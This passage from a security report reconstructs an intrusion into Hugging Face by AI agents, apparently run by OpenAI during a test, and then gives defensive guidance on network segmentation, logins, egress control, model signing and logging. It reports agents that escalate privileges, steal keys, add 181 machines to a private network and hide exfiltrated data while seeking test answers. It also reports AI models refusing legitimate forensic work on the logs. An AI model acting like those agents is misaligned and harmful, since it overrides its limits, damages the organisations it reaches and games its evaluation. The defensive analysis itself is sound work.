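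At 19:53 they created a Pod with access to all of the node's files, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This gave them root access to the machine. They repeated this on other nodes until they had programs on eleven of them. These programs restarted themselves, so deleting the Pods alone would not have removed the agents, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out.

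The agents sent the results of their commands out through Hugging Face's own public interface and hid some of them in datasets they had created there. They also used public text- and file-sharing services. noze notes that a filter blocking addresses with a bad reputation would not have stopped this traffic, and Hugging Face could hardly have blocked its own website.

### What the 136 keys opened

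Six minutes after becoming root, the agents used the password from the worker's environment variables to log in to the internal database that supports dataset processing. The password had no expiry date. It did not give them access to the main database behind Hugging Face's website.

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's secret objects, in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. One object held 136 keys, and a single request returned them all. Encrypting the stored object would not have helped, because the control plane decrypts it for any account with permission to read it. Two of the 136 keys gave the agents most of their later access.

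The first key was for Tailscale, which connects a company's machines in a private network, wherever they are. Hugging Face used the key to add machines that automatically test new code. The key was reusable, and the agents used it to add 181 machines from outside the company, according to Tailscale. The network treated these as Hugging Face's own test machines and let them connect to internal systems. A firewall between the internet and the company would have made little difference, since the agents' machines were already on the internal network.

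The other key belonged to a connector, an internal service that gives programs access to the clusters. Hugging Face had used the same key for the connector on every cluster and had given it full administrator rights. At 22:43, the agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second. They also reached most of the other clusters that accepted it.

The harvested secrets also included a signing key that Hugging Face used to issue identity tokens. Services check a token's signature to decide whether it is genuine. A stolen token works only until it expires, but the signing key let the agents create as many valid tokens as they liked. Hugging Face saw them use forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. trackr.live adds that replacing a signing key may not end the danger at once, because some services save a copy of the information they use to check signatures and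 may accept tokens signed with the old key until they refresh that copy.

On 12 July, the agents turned to the company's source code. They had obtained a token for a GitHub App, an account through which a program works on GitHub. The token let them read and change the contents of a few internal repositories and propose changes for others to approve.

### Read access, write access and actual changes

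Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets. This number covers only customers' content, and Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against mistaking it for the extent of the whole intrusion. The agents also read much more material that belonged to the company, and they could have changed far more than they did.

| System | What the agents read | What they could have changed | What they changed |
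|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | Five datasets, and technical records of searches on the dataset server | Not established | No tampering found |
| Internal dataset database | Some of its contents | Not established | No writes found |
| Kubernetes clusters | Secret objects, including the one with 136 keys | Almost anything on the clusters where they were administrators | Created Pods and took over eleven nodes |
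| Private network | Addresses of internal systems | Its membership | Added 181 machines |
| Internal code repositories | A small number of repositories | The code in them | Proposed a change; nothing reached users |
| Public models and software packages | Already public | Not established | No tampering found |

The evidence in the last column is stronger for some entries than for others. Hugging Face compared its published containers and packages with their expected fingerprints, which is good evidence that nobody had altered them. For the database, it relied on an audit log and network traffic records, which showed no writes or bulk copying. The agents could still have taken a small amount of data.

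The reports on the repositories are harder to reconcile. noze writes that a review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but also that the agents opened a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes from one branch to another. A pull request normally requires a branch with at least one changed file. Dubach writes more cautiously that no unauthorised change shipped, meaning that none became part of the software Hugging Face runs or publishes.

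### How the company's account changed

The first notice came three days after the agents lost access, when Hugging Face didn't yet know which models had attacked it or whether customers' data was involved. The notice described both flaws in the dataset worker as ways to run code, but the later timeline showed that the first flaw only revealed files. The difference matters to other companies because a worker that never runs uploaded code can still expose its passwords.

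Hugging Face also corrected its published timeline. An early version could be read as saying that the agents had spent four and a half days inside the company's systems. The whole operation lasted that long, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They spent the rest of the time preparing the attack from a code-testing server outside the company.

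That server ran on the platform of Modal Labs, a cloud company. A Modal customer had left it open to the internet, though some reports said the agents had hacked Modal itself. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had "quietly" updated its text to say that Modal's own systems were not compromised.

On 30 July, Hugging Face made a further correction, this time to its description of the five datasets. It had first said that they contained solutions to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the new text, in which the company says only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the test. Hugging Face has therefore not confirmed that the agents found the answers they were looking for. Some later articles still repeat the original claim.

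### Controls that held

Delinea counted five controls that limited the damage. The list of approved web addresses blocked the first attempts to reach the metadata service. Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys. The agents could not reach the main production database from where they were, because it accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses. Rules on what the automated build system may run stopped the agents from using their repository access to alter the company's software.

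The last control was the limited set of permissions that Hugging Face had given the node's identity in Amazon's cloud. Amazon refused every change the agents requested with that identity, though they may not have intended to make the changes. Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request in a test mode, in which Amazon checks whether the user has permission but does not carry out the action. A criminal would have got the same refusals, but might have done real harm with any request Amazon allowed.

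All five worked without anyone noticing the intrusion. That was important on a weekend when nobody responded to the alarms for many hours.

### The alert that reached nobody

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security records and pick out related events. The system connected the signs of the intrusion and identified an attack, but it did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the employee on duty. The company says it lost "precious time" as a result.

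On 13 July, the security team worked out that the agents were getting in through the dataset worker and cut off their access. OpenAI had not warned the team. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials OpenAI's models had used by the time OpenAI asked it to.

There were other signs that nobody acted on. The agents used the node's credentials from addresses at two outside hosting companies, although the credentials belonged to a machine in Amazon's cloud. Most of the 181 machines they added to the private network were really a disguised code-testing server. A rule that checked where each credential was used could have rejected many of these requests. Delinea and Tailscale both argue this, and both sell products that do something similar. Elastic, another security company, has matched its own detection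 rules to the stages of the intrusion.

### Reading the attack log with AI

To find out which credentials to cancel, Hugging Face had to know what the agents had taken. It compared its own records with some of the agents' logs, which it had recovered from the outside server during the response. There were too many actions to read by hand. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, the company's interactive replay, gives the total as 17,613.

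The company first gave the logs to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

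The agents had split, scrambled and compressed much of the data they sent out. A simple search of the logs for passwords and keys found only about a quarter of the secrets. The researchers found the rest after they worked out the method, with the model's help, and reversed it. If they had relied on the first search, they might have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

Hugging Face says that its AI tools did in hours what would normally take days. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is sensible, though a small company may not have the hardware for a large model. Hugging Face stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It doesn't report how often GLM-5.2 misread an action, so the smaller counts in the timeline may contain errors. The most important findings are more reliable because the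 company could check them against its own records.

### What Hugging Face changed

Most of the repairs correspond to a particular step in the agents' route.

| Weakness the agents used | Change by Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| The dataset worker revealed local files and ran code from settings files | Closed both flaws |
| Pods could reach the metadata service | Blocked it for all Pods |
| The cluster accepted Pods with full access to a node | Introduced stricter rules for new Pods |
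| All clusters shared one connector credential | Shut down the connector and began rebuilding it |
| Long-lived keys were stored together | Replaced them and moved more programs to workload identities |
| Systems accepted credentials from any address | Tightened the limits on origin and planned a tool to flag unusual ones |
| A serious alert called nobody | Made serious alerts call an employee within minutes on any day |

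Replacing credentials was probably the largest task. Hugging Face replaced all its infrastructure credentials, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt one of its main clusters from scratch. Delinea explains that the company had to go this far because when many systems share a long-lived key, the owner can't tell from their records which one used it, and so can't prove that a thief stayed out of any of them. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, although it had found no sign that the agents had taken them.

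Tailscale wrote that it should have been able to prevent the intrusion, even though the agents had exploited no flaw in its product. It mainly suggested that the reusable key was unnecessary, because test machines can authenticate with a workload identity each time they join the network. Using workload identities would have removed one of the two most useful keys from the secret object. An intruder on a genuine test machine could still have used that machine's identity, but could not have used it on 181 others.

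### Was Hugging Face badly prepared?

Analysts disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the company's settings and how much to the nature of the intruder. noze argues that the intrusion became serious because of three ordinary mistakes: sharing the connector credential, keeping the signing key among the cluster's secrets and leaving the VPN key within the agents' reach. Delinea says none of the decisive steps required an AI's speed and a human could have taken them too. trackr.live says the agents took two clusters in one second because one credential opened both, and that a person with that credential would have had them "by lunch".

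Hugging Face had admitted most of these facts before the critics wrote. In its timeline, the company says it had "wrongly provisioned" the service behind the connector, and it names the missing rule on Pods and the storage driver's excessive rights. It argues in its defence that such weaknesses are common and that AI agents have made them more harmful. Agents can try more routes than a person and replace a failed attempt faster, so they could continue even though most of the 17,600 actions failed. They also leave far more evidence for defenders to read.

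The two positions are compatible, and the recorded times partly support both. The agents read the Pod's token at 10:10 but did not become root on the node until 19:53, almost ten hours later. From there, they needed less than three hours to become administrators of several clusters. By Delinea's count, the three phases in which they moved through the internal systems took only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total. A human team might well have given up on the rest or taken weeks over it. Once the agents had the right keys, the settings determined how far they got.

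For a defender, the ten hours matter more than the one second between the first cluster and the second, which was too short for anyone to respond. An employee alerted on Saturday afternoon could have removed the agents from a single Pod before they had seen any of the 136 keys. Sysdig's records of the marimo intrusion in May show a similar pattern of a long pause followed by a few very fast steps.

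### The limits of one unusual case

The intrusion shows that AI agents can cross a well-known company's internal systems without a person directing each step, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Dubach calls it one unusual evaluation, and several of its features would be rare in an ordinary attack. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test, and the main model was an internal prototype unavailable to the public. Few criminals could run hundreds of agents on such a model for days.

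The small amount of damage reflects the agents' unusual aim as much as Hugging Face's defences. The agents were looking for test solutions, so they had little use for most of what they found. A thief with the same 136 keys might have sold them, and an extortionist such as the operator of JADEPUFFER might have encrypted the clusters.

The AI intruders were also not careful to hide. Elastic lists signs that they were machines, such as repeating steps that had already succeeded, following a skilled attack with a meaningless command, and searching for words from the test. Companies can look for these signs, but a later model may show fewer of them, and a patient human intruder would show none.

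Independent checks cover only part of the incident. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face investigate what happened inside its clusters, but the published account is Hugging Face's own.

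## Separating networks and controlling access

At Hugging Face, a private link kept the agents out of the main production database, but one stolen key let their machines join the internal network. A company therefore has to decide both which systems may connect to each other and what each system requires from whoever connects.

### Seven zones and 42 connections

Suppose the bank divides its systems into seven zones: employees' laptops, the code repository, notebooks, training machines, the experiment tracker with its model registry, the artifact store, and serving (the machines that run finished models). Each zone could open connections to the six others, so there are 7 × 6 = 42 possible connections, counting each direction separately. The direction is set by which zone opens the connection. Data can flow both ways once it is open, so a laptop that may connect to the tracker can also download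 from it.

On a flat network, which has no internal barriers, all 42 connections are open. The work needs only ten.

| Zone | May open connections to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | code repository, notebooks, tracker | to write code, open notebooks and look at results |
| Notebooks | code repository, training machines, tracker | to fetch code, start training jobs and record runs |
| Training machines | code repository, tracker | to fetch code, record runs and hand in models |
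| Tracker | artifact store | to store and fetch model files |
| Serving | tracker | to find and load the approved model |
| Code repository | none | it only answers requests |
| Artifact store | none | it only answers requests |

The table assumes MLflow's default arrangement, in which the tracking server passes files to and from the artifact store. If notebooks, training machines and serving systems used the store directly, the bank would need up to 13 connections. The example leaves out payment records, the company directory and other systems that a real plan must include.

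Firewall rules can close the other 32 connections. For instance, a laptop could no longer connect to a training machine or the artifact store, and a training machine could no longer connect to serving.

However, an intruder can pass through one zone to reach another, such as going from a laptop to a training machine through a notebook, or to the artifact store through the tracker. If these indirect routes are included, an intruder can reach five of the six other zones from a laptop, four from a notebook, three from a training machine, two from serving and one from the tracker, which makes 15 of the original 42 pairs. At each extra step, the intruder has to take over a system or find a credential, which takes time and may attract attention. Serving is the only zone an intruder can't reach from a laptop, but it will still load a tampered model if the intruder puts one in the artifact store.

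CISA recommends this kind of division in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) and advises companies to introduce it in phases. It makes researchers' work less convenient. When a training job hangs, a data scientist has to investigate through a notebook instead of logging in to the machine from a laptop. Large files take longer to transfer because they pass through the tracker, and a new tool doesn't work until someone adds a firewall rule for it.

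### IBM's two routes through the zones

The bank can check its plan against the two routes IBM's testers took from a phished employee, one to the model registry and the other to a training machine.

| Step | Connection it needs | With 32 connections closed |
|---|---|---|
| **To the registry** | | |
| Move to a data scientist's workstation | laptop to laptop, inside one zone | still works |
| Log in to the notebook platform | laptops to notebooks | still works |
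| Log in to MLflow with the password in the notebook | laptops or notebooks to tracker | still works |
| Download the model | tracker to artifact store | still works |
| **To a training machine** | | |
| Find a repository token on a file share | outside the seven zones | still works |
| Change the training code | laptops to code repository | still works |
| Wait for the machine to fetch the code | training machines to code repository | still works |
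| Take control through a connection from the machine | training machines to the testers' computer | fails if that computer is a laptop in the bank; works if it is on the internet |

The bank has closed three quarters of its connections, but this stopped hardly any of the testers' movement between systems because they used valid credentials on the same paths as the data scientists. The bank cannot close those paths without stopping the data scientists' work.

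Separating zones does not block the first step toward the registry, because that step takes place inside a single zone. The bank could block connections between laptops, which office work seldom requires, and put the data scientists' computers in their own zone. Other employees' laptops would then need no connection to notebooks or the tracker, and a stolen MLflow password would be useless on them. This would make the IBM testers' route harder but might not block it, because they had administrator rights in the company directory, and administrators usually keep some way of managing every workstation.

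Cloud platforms need a separate restriction because an intruder with a data scientist's login may be able to open Azure ML from anywhere, without passing through the bank's firewall. Hawkins recommends limiting the internet addresses from which people can open notebooks or reach the storage behind the models. Data scientists who travel or work from home must then connect through the company's network.

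Segmentation works much better against an intruder who starts on a system that isn't used for machine learning, such as the outdated web server through which the PCPJack worm can enter. The bank could block connections from that server to its Ray cluster without inconveniencing researchers.

### A login in front of every tool

Where network paths stay open, the tool itself has to check who is connecting. JFrog advises companies to make sure that authentication is available and switched on. It also advises them to disable pipelines, model serving or the registry if they don't use them, since an intruder can't abuse a feature that isn't running.

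With single sign-on, employees log in to the company's identity service, and each tool accepts that service's confirmation instead of keeping its own passwords. For a tool without a login, such as an older Ray cluster, the company can install a proxy that sends visitors to the identity service and forwards requests only from those who have logged in. The tool must then accept connections only from the proxy, or an intruder on the internal network can connect to the tool directly.

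Single sign-on lets the bank shut a compromised employee out of all its tools by disabling one account, but an intruder with one stolen session may also get into all of them. Researchers lose little time because they log in only once. Training scripts can't fill in a login page, so administrators often let programs in with a token instead, and an intruder who finds the token can use it too.

Ray's developers and JFrog disagreed about whether a trusted network can replace a login. NIST, the American standards agency, is closer to JFrog's position. Its *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) says that being on the internal network should not by itself earn a user or machine any trust. The cases support NIST, because the intruders in most of them were on an internal network within minutes or hours. But the bank needs restricted network access as well as logins, because logins can have flaws, as those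 in marimo, Milvus and Kestra did. Restricted access would still have protected those servers from most of the outside world.

### Multi-factor login and separate accounts

Hawkins wants multi-factor authentication for everyone who uses the training systems. It would stop an intruder who has only a data scientist's password, but not one who has copied a cookie from the data scientist's browser.

The type of second factor also matters. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) do not count six-digit codes as resistant to phishing, because a victim can be tricked into typing one into a fake website. Passkeys and hardware security keys check the website's address and won't work on a fake one. But they don't stop device code phishing, which IBM's testers used to get into Azure ML, because the victim logs in on Microsoft's genuine page. The bank would have to turn off device code login for everyone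 who doesn't need it, which is probably nearly all of its data scientists.

Hawkins also suggests giving people a separate account that they use only for machine-learning systems, "if possible". The account's credentials should go in a privileged access management system, which stores the passwords of powerful accounts and controls who can use them. An intruder who phished a data scientist's email password could not then use it to reach the models.

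IBM's testers took the login from a workstation, so they could have taken the second account's login as well if the data scientist used both accounts there. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, recommends that administrators work from privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for sensitive tasks. If the bank extended this to data scientists, they could not read email or browse the web on the computer they use for notebooks. That is probably the most disruptive measure in this section, so the bank might reserve it for the few people who can change the registry or release a model.

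### Credentials for programs

Multi-factor authentication doesn't protect the token on the file share or the MLflow password in the notebook, because programs use these credentials without a person present. The bank can make them expire sooner, limit what they allow or store them somewhere safer.

Hawkins recommends expiry dates for personal access tokens. The key that LiteLLM's developers leaked and forgot to cancel still worked when an intruder used it 136 days later. A key with a 90-day limit would have stopped working by then. But expiry does little against an intruder who acts quickly. In May, the marimo intruder copied a database within six minutes of first using the stolen cloud key, so even a key that expired after an hour would have allowed enough time.

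Short-lived credentials can also interrupt work. If a training job runs for four days and its login lasts one, the job may fail unless the program can renew the login. Cloud platforms renew a workload identity's credentials automatically, so this is mostly a setup problem. Personal tokens are more of a nuisance because researchers have to replace them by hand.

A workload identity should also permit no more than the program needs. Microsoft recommends running an AI gateway under its own account and giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit, to cap the bill a thief could run up. Working out the right permissions is slow, and a researcher who tries something new will sometimes get an error message and have to wait for an administrator. The comparison of the bank's two MLflow servers shows the benefit of restricting permissions.

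Advice on where to keep secrets varies. MLflow's documentation offers environment variables as an alternative to writing the password in the code. Hawkins recommends that notebooks fetch credentials from an encrypted file or a secrets manager, a service that stores passwords and provides them to authorised programs. Microsoft tells owners of AI gateways not to keep provider keys in environment variables.

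Someone who controls an authorised program can still get its secrets from a secrets manager, as the marimo intrusion in May showed. But the manager lets the bank decide which programs can read each secret, replace a stolen secret in one place and see who has requested it. If a tool accepts a workload identity directly, the bank doesn't need to store a secret for it.

For notebooks, Hawkins also recommends running Jupyter under an account with few rights, which limits what an intruder can do to the machine. He suggests a time limit on running code, which would cut off an intruder's long session but also a data scientist's overnight experiment, so long jobs would have to move to a training machine. He also recommends a "virtual environment" to reduce the damage. If he means Python's feature of that name, it only separates one project's libraries from another's and does not restrict an intruder.

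He advises shutting down cloud machines automatically on a schedule and deleting those that nobody needs. This also saves the bank money, though someone returning to an experiment after a break may have to wait for the machine to start.

### Limiting outgoing connections

Restricting outgoing connections, known as egress control, limits connections like the one IBM's testers used to control the training machine. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing traffic from AI gateways except to approved addresses, such as those of the model providers. It separately advises blocking connections to bare numerical addresses and to unusual ports (a port is a number that identifies the service a connection is for).

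Microsoft lists where the intruders' programs connected in its three investigations, so readers can work out which of Microsoft's rules should have stopped those connections. It doesn't say what outgoing traffic the systems' owners had allowed.

| Outgoing traffic | Blocking bare addresses and unusual ports | Allowing only approved addresses |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: contact with the attacker's server at a bare address | stops it | stops it |
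| LiteLLM: contact through a domain name that stands for a bare address | may miss it | stops it |
| LiteLLM: messages hidden in the names of websites the machine looks up | misses it | may miss it |
| RAGFlow: stolen provider keys | stops it | stops it |
| Kestra: the intruder's remote control | stops it | stops it |
| Kestra: contact with a mining service through the usual port for secure websites | may miss it | stops it |
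| Kestra: results saved in Kestra's own storage | misses it | misses it |

The hidden messages are a problem because a machine can send them without connecting to the attacker. The company's name server translates website names into addresses, and the machine sends it a lookup for a name that contains the stolen data. The name server forwards the lookup to the server responsible for that name, and the attacker controls that server. Microsoft therefore advises companies to filter and record these lookups as well.

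At the bank, training machines, the tracker and serving systems need to reach few or no outside addresses, so strict rules there would cause researchers little trouble. Strict rules on notebooks would cause more, because data scientists constantly download Python packages, models and datasets. If an approved list makes them wait a day for each new source, they will be tempted to work on a personal laptop instead.

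Approving a whole public site is quick but gives weak protection, because attackers can keep malicious files there, as one did with a remote-control program on Hugging Face. An internal mirror, a server that holds copies of outside packages and models, is better because it can hold back new versions for a few days. The malicious LiteLLM release was on Python's public package site for less than two hours, so a mirror with such a delay would probably never have offered it. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to let those through at once.

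Egress control also can't stop data from leaving by a permitted path. Malicious training code could save the passwords it finds as an ordinary output file in the tracker. An intruder with a data scientist's login could then download the file.

### Separate rights to train and to release

An intruder can replace a stored model without an outgoing connection, and the registry entry looks the same afterwards. The bank can prevent an unnoticed replacement by not letting anyone who can produce a model deploy it alone.

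It would divide the work between four identities.

| Identity | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | hand in a candidate model | change a released model |
| Approver, who did not train the model | approve one particular version | change its files |
| Release program | copy the approved version to a separate store and sign it | train models or run the researchers' code |
| Serving | read released models and check signatures | write to either store |

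To sign a model, the release program computes a fingerprint of the model's files and uses a private key, which only it holds, to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The serving system has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Before loading a model, the serving system recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If an intruder has added a command to the files, the fingerprints differ and the serving system does not load the model.

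An unsigned fingerprint would not be enough if the bank stored it next to the model, because an intruder who could replace the model could also replace the fingerprint. The serving system would also have to check a pickle file before loading it, because loading the file would run any command the intruder had put in it.

The signature should also cover the model's name, version and purpose. Otherwise, an intruder who could edit the registry might move the "champion" label to an old fraud-detection model with a known weakness. The old file would still have a valid signature because the bank once approved it. The serving system therefore needs a signed statement of which version is current, as well as proof that the file is genuine.

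Hawkins recommends checking the integrity of models but doesn't specify how. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the NSA and its partners name digital signatures and checksums (or fingerprints) as ways to do this. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) also suggests signatures, as well as requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights.

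JFrog advises companies to allow only model formats that can't run code when they load, such as safetensors, and to scan the rest. This protects against hidden commands but not altered weights. A signature shows only that a model hasn't changed since it was approved, so if an intruder had already tampered with the training data or code, the bank would sign the bad model itself.

*SecMLOps*, a framework by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), divides responsibilities among eight roles. Data scientists develop the models, a DevOps engineer maintains the automated release process, and a SecMLOps engineer tests security and responds to incidents. Few companies have a person for each role, but even with three people, the bank could bar whoever trained a model from approving it. Dividing roles restricts what people can do only if their accounts have different rights.

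Requiring two approvals is only as secure as the approvers' accounts, as LiteLLM's developers learned from the intruder who had two engineers' tokens. The developers had relaxed a rule because it slowed down their updates, and that rule might have stopped the malicious release.

The bank would face the same pressure, because a pipeline that retrains the fraud model every night can't wait for a person to approve each new version. The release program could sign a model automatically if it passes its tests and differs little from the last one, and call for an approver only when something looks unusual. This would keep the pipeline fast, but an intruder who controls the training code could then get a malicious model signed without human review, as long as it met those two conditions.

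### Protecting weights from stronger attackers

RAND, an American research institute, has studied how developers of the most capable models could prevent theft of their weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five security levels. The lowest level is meant to withstand amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable states.

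RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and making the interfaces to the model hard to misuse. Most researchers could then send requests to the model but not copy it. IBM's approach gives data scientists' accounts better protection but still lets them download models.

These controls also slow work down more. A researcher who wants to change a model's weights or study its inner workings can't simply load it in a notebook. That delay may be reasonable for a developer whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but it would be excessive for the bank's fraud model. The customers' payment records probably deserve the stricter protection. RAND also based its advice on known attacks and experts' opinions, not on trials of the measures.

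### Which measures have evidence behind them

Some of these measures have been tested in real intrusions and in the laboratory, but rarely in a way that allows comparison with a company that lacked them.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Private network links, approved addresses and narrow cloud permissions | Each limited what the agents could do at Hugging Face |
| A separate container for each model | Held in JFrog's test of KServe, which did not include a flaw in the operating system |
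| Approval by a second person | Failed at LiteLLM |
| Model signing | The cryptography is well tested, but no published intrusion describes a signature check that stopped a replaced model |
| Single sign-on, separate accounts and expiring tokens for machine-learning work | Expert judgement, supported by cases in which a missing login or an old key let an intruder in |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because an intrusion through an unprotected server shows that the owner should have required a login, but not how far the intruder would have got with stolen credentials. IBM could provide better evidence by repeating its tests after clients had followed its advice, but Hawkins reports no such tests.

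The effects on researchers' work are even less certain. Zhang and colleagues measured how security measures affected the performance of a pedestrian-detection system, but they did not measure the hours researchers lose to logins, blocked downloads and approvals. The estimates of speed in this section are therefore judgements too.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral entered internal systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They did not reach the model weights. Network separation may be the reason, but the public facts don't establish that.

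*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a test by Cathedral, which four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier. They ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. The AI agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

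Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. Anthropic says that Cathedral had first spent several days trying unsuccessfully to break into Anthropic's own software.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts of some customers and partners and basic user account records. The company says the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or weights. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed it was fixed, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws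 on the Washington Post.

The agents entered through the third-party software and are known to have reached only the business systems. In the published account, no machine-learning system was involved.

There are at least three possible reasons why the agents didn't reach the weights. Anthropic may keep them on systems that its business software can't connect to, as RAND's advice would suggest. Cathedral may not have tried to reach them, since it says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Or Anthropic may have cut the agents off before they could get there. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are some evidence of good defences, but nobody has said which systems they targeted.

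The two companies also disagree about what happened. Anthropic says Cathedral broke some of the programme's rules, did not disclose everything it had done and exaggerated the importance of its findings for national security. Cathedral's report was still a draft in late October, and neither company had named the suppliers or the flaws. Without a list of what the agents tried after they got in, outsiders can't tell whether a particular barrier stopped them or they never tested it.

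Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although many companies struggle with the applications they connect to their systems.

Those connections would be missing from the bank's plan of seven zones. Cloud services often use a token to exchange data directly over the internet, so their traffic never crosses the bank's firewall. The bank would have to list which outside applications hold such tokens and what each token permits. It should also search its chat messages for passwords. Hawkins names file shares and internal websites among the places where intruders find logins for training systems, and a chat archive could easily contain them too. An intruder who found a valid tracker login there could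 use it from any machine allowed to connect to the tracker, even if the chat service had no connection to it.

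## Monitoring and response

Restricted networks and logins can't stop an intruder who uses a data scientist's account for things the data scientist is allowed to do. The company has to notice the intrusion in its records, which is difficult because ordinary machine-learning work resembles an attack. Data scientists run new code every day, download very large files and start expensive machines at short notice, any of which would justify an alarm on an accountant's computer.

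Fixed limits on request volume don't solve the problem. In *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, Elastic describes a rule that flags accounts sending large numbers of requests to one model on Amazon Bedrock, but warns that chat applications, evaluation pipelines and load tests "will exceed any fixed threshold". If the bank raised the limit until these stopped causing alarms, a thief could send just as many requests unnoticed.

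### The logs a company needs

If the bank's systems run in Amazon's cloud, it needs five kinds of log, and most of them are off or incomplete by default.

| Log | What it can show | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Who listed models, changed a notebook or started a machine, and from which address | Nothing for the past 90 days; set up an archive to keep records longer |
| Storage | Who downloaded or replaced a model file | Turn it on and pay for it |
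| Kubernetes cluster | Who read stored secrets, requested tokens or created Pods | Turn it on for each cluster |
| Experiment tracker | Which models someone looked up or downloaded | Save the web server's record of requests and copy it elsewhere |
| Host (the machine itself) | Which programs started, what they read and where they connected | Install monitoring software |

CloudTrail, Amazon's log for cloud accounts, automatically records management events, such as listing models or changing a notebook's start-up script. Downloads and uploads of stored files are data events, which CloudTrail leaves out by default and charges extra to record, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. The free 90-day history never includes them. With the default settings, the bank could therefore see that someone had looked up the fraud model but not that they had downloaded it, and turning on data event logging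 after the theft would not recover the missing records.

The bank can limit the cost by logging only the buckets that hold models or customer records. It should log reads as well as writes, because an intruder can steal files without changing them.

By default, Microsoft and Google also record changes to settings but not most access to data. To record data access in Azure, the owner has to create a separate setting for each resource, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. Microsoft documents that once this setting is on, the log for an Azure ML registry includes the user, the item and its version for every read and write. In Google Cloud, administrators can exempt chosen accounts from data access logging, according to Google's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, so an intruder who took over an exempted backup account could read data without appearing in those logs.

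Amazon's Kubernetes service doesn't save its audit log unless the owner turns logging on. Even then, AWS delivers entries on a "best effort" basis, according to its *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

For MLflow, Hawkins recommends recording every request and sending the records to a central system. This is still good advice, but his instructions are for a web server program that MLflow replaced as its default in version 3.5.0. According to MLflow's *Security Configuration*, an owner who follows them now would switch back to the old program and lose some of MLflow's newer protections.

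The bank needs both the tracking server's log and the storage log to trace a download. By default, MLflow fetches files with the tracking server's own identity, so the storage log shows the tracking server as the requester no matter who asked for the model. To identify the person, the bank has to check the tracking server's log or the log of a login proxy in front of it. Since version 3.15.0, MLflow can also let users transfer large files directly to and from cloud storage through temporary links. The tracking server's log would then probably show the request for a link but not the transfer.

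An intruder with enough rights may delete logs, so the bank should copy them to a separate account that data scientists and training jobs can't change. Azure also offers storage in which nobody can alter the records.

### IBM's detection rules

Hawkins has published rules for several of IBM's attack scenarios. The SageMaker rules flag an account that carries out a particular set of actions from a single IP address within 24 hours.

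| Suspected attack | Actions that trigger the rule |
|---|---|
| Stealing a model | Listing the models, looking up the details of one and downloading a file |
| Replacing a model | The same actions and an upload |
| Adding a malicious start-up script | Listing notebooks, creating a script, changing a notebook's settings, and stopping and restarting the notebook |

The first two rules also apply only if the account has checked whether the bucket keeps old versions of its files. Hawkins doesn't explain this condition. IBM's attack tool may make this check automatically, in which case an intruder using a different tool might not trigger them. Dropping the condition would catch more intruders but cause more false alarms.

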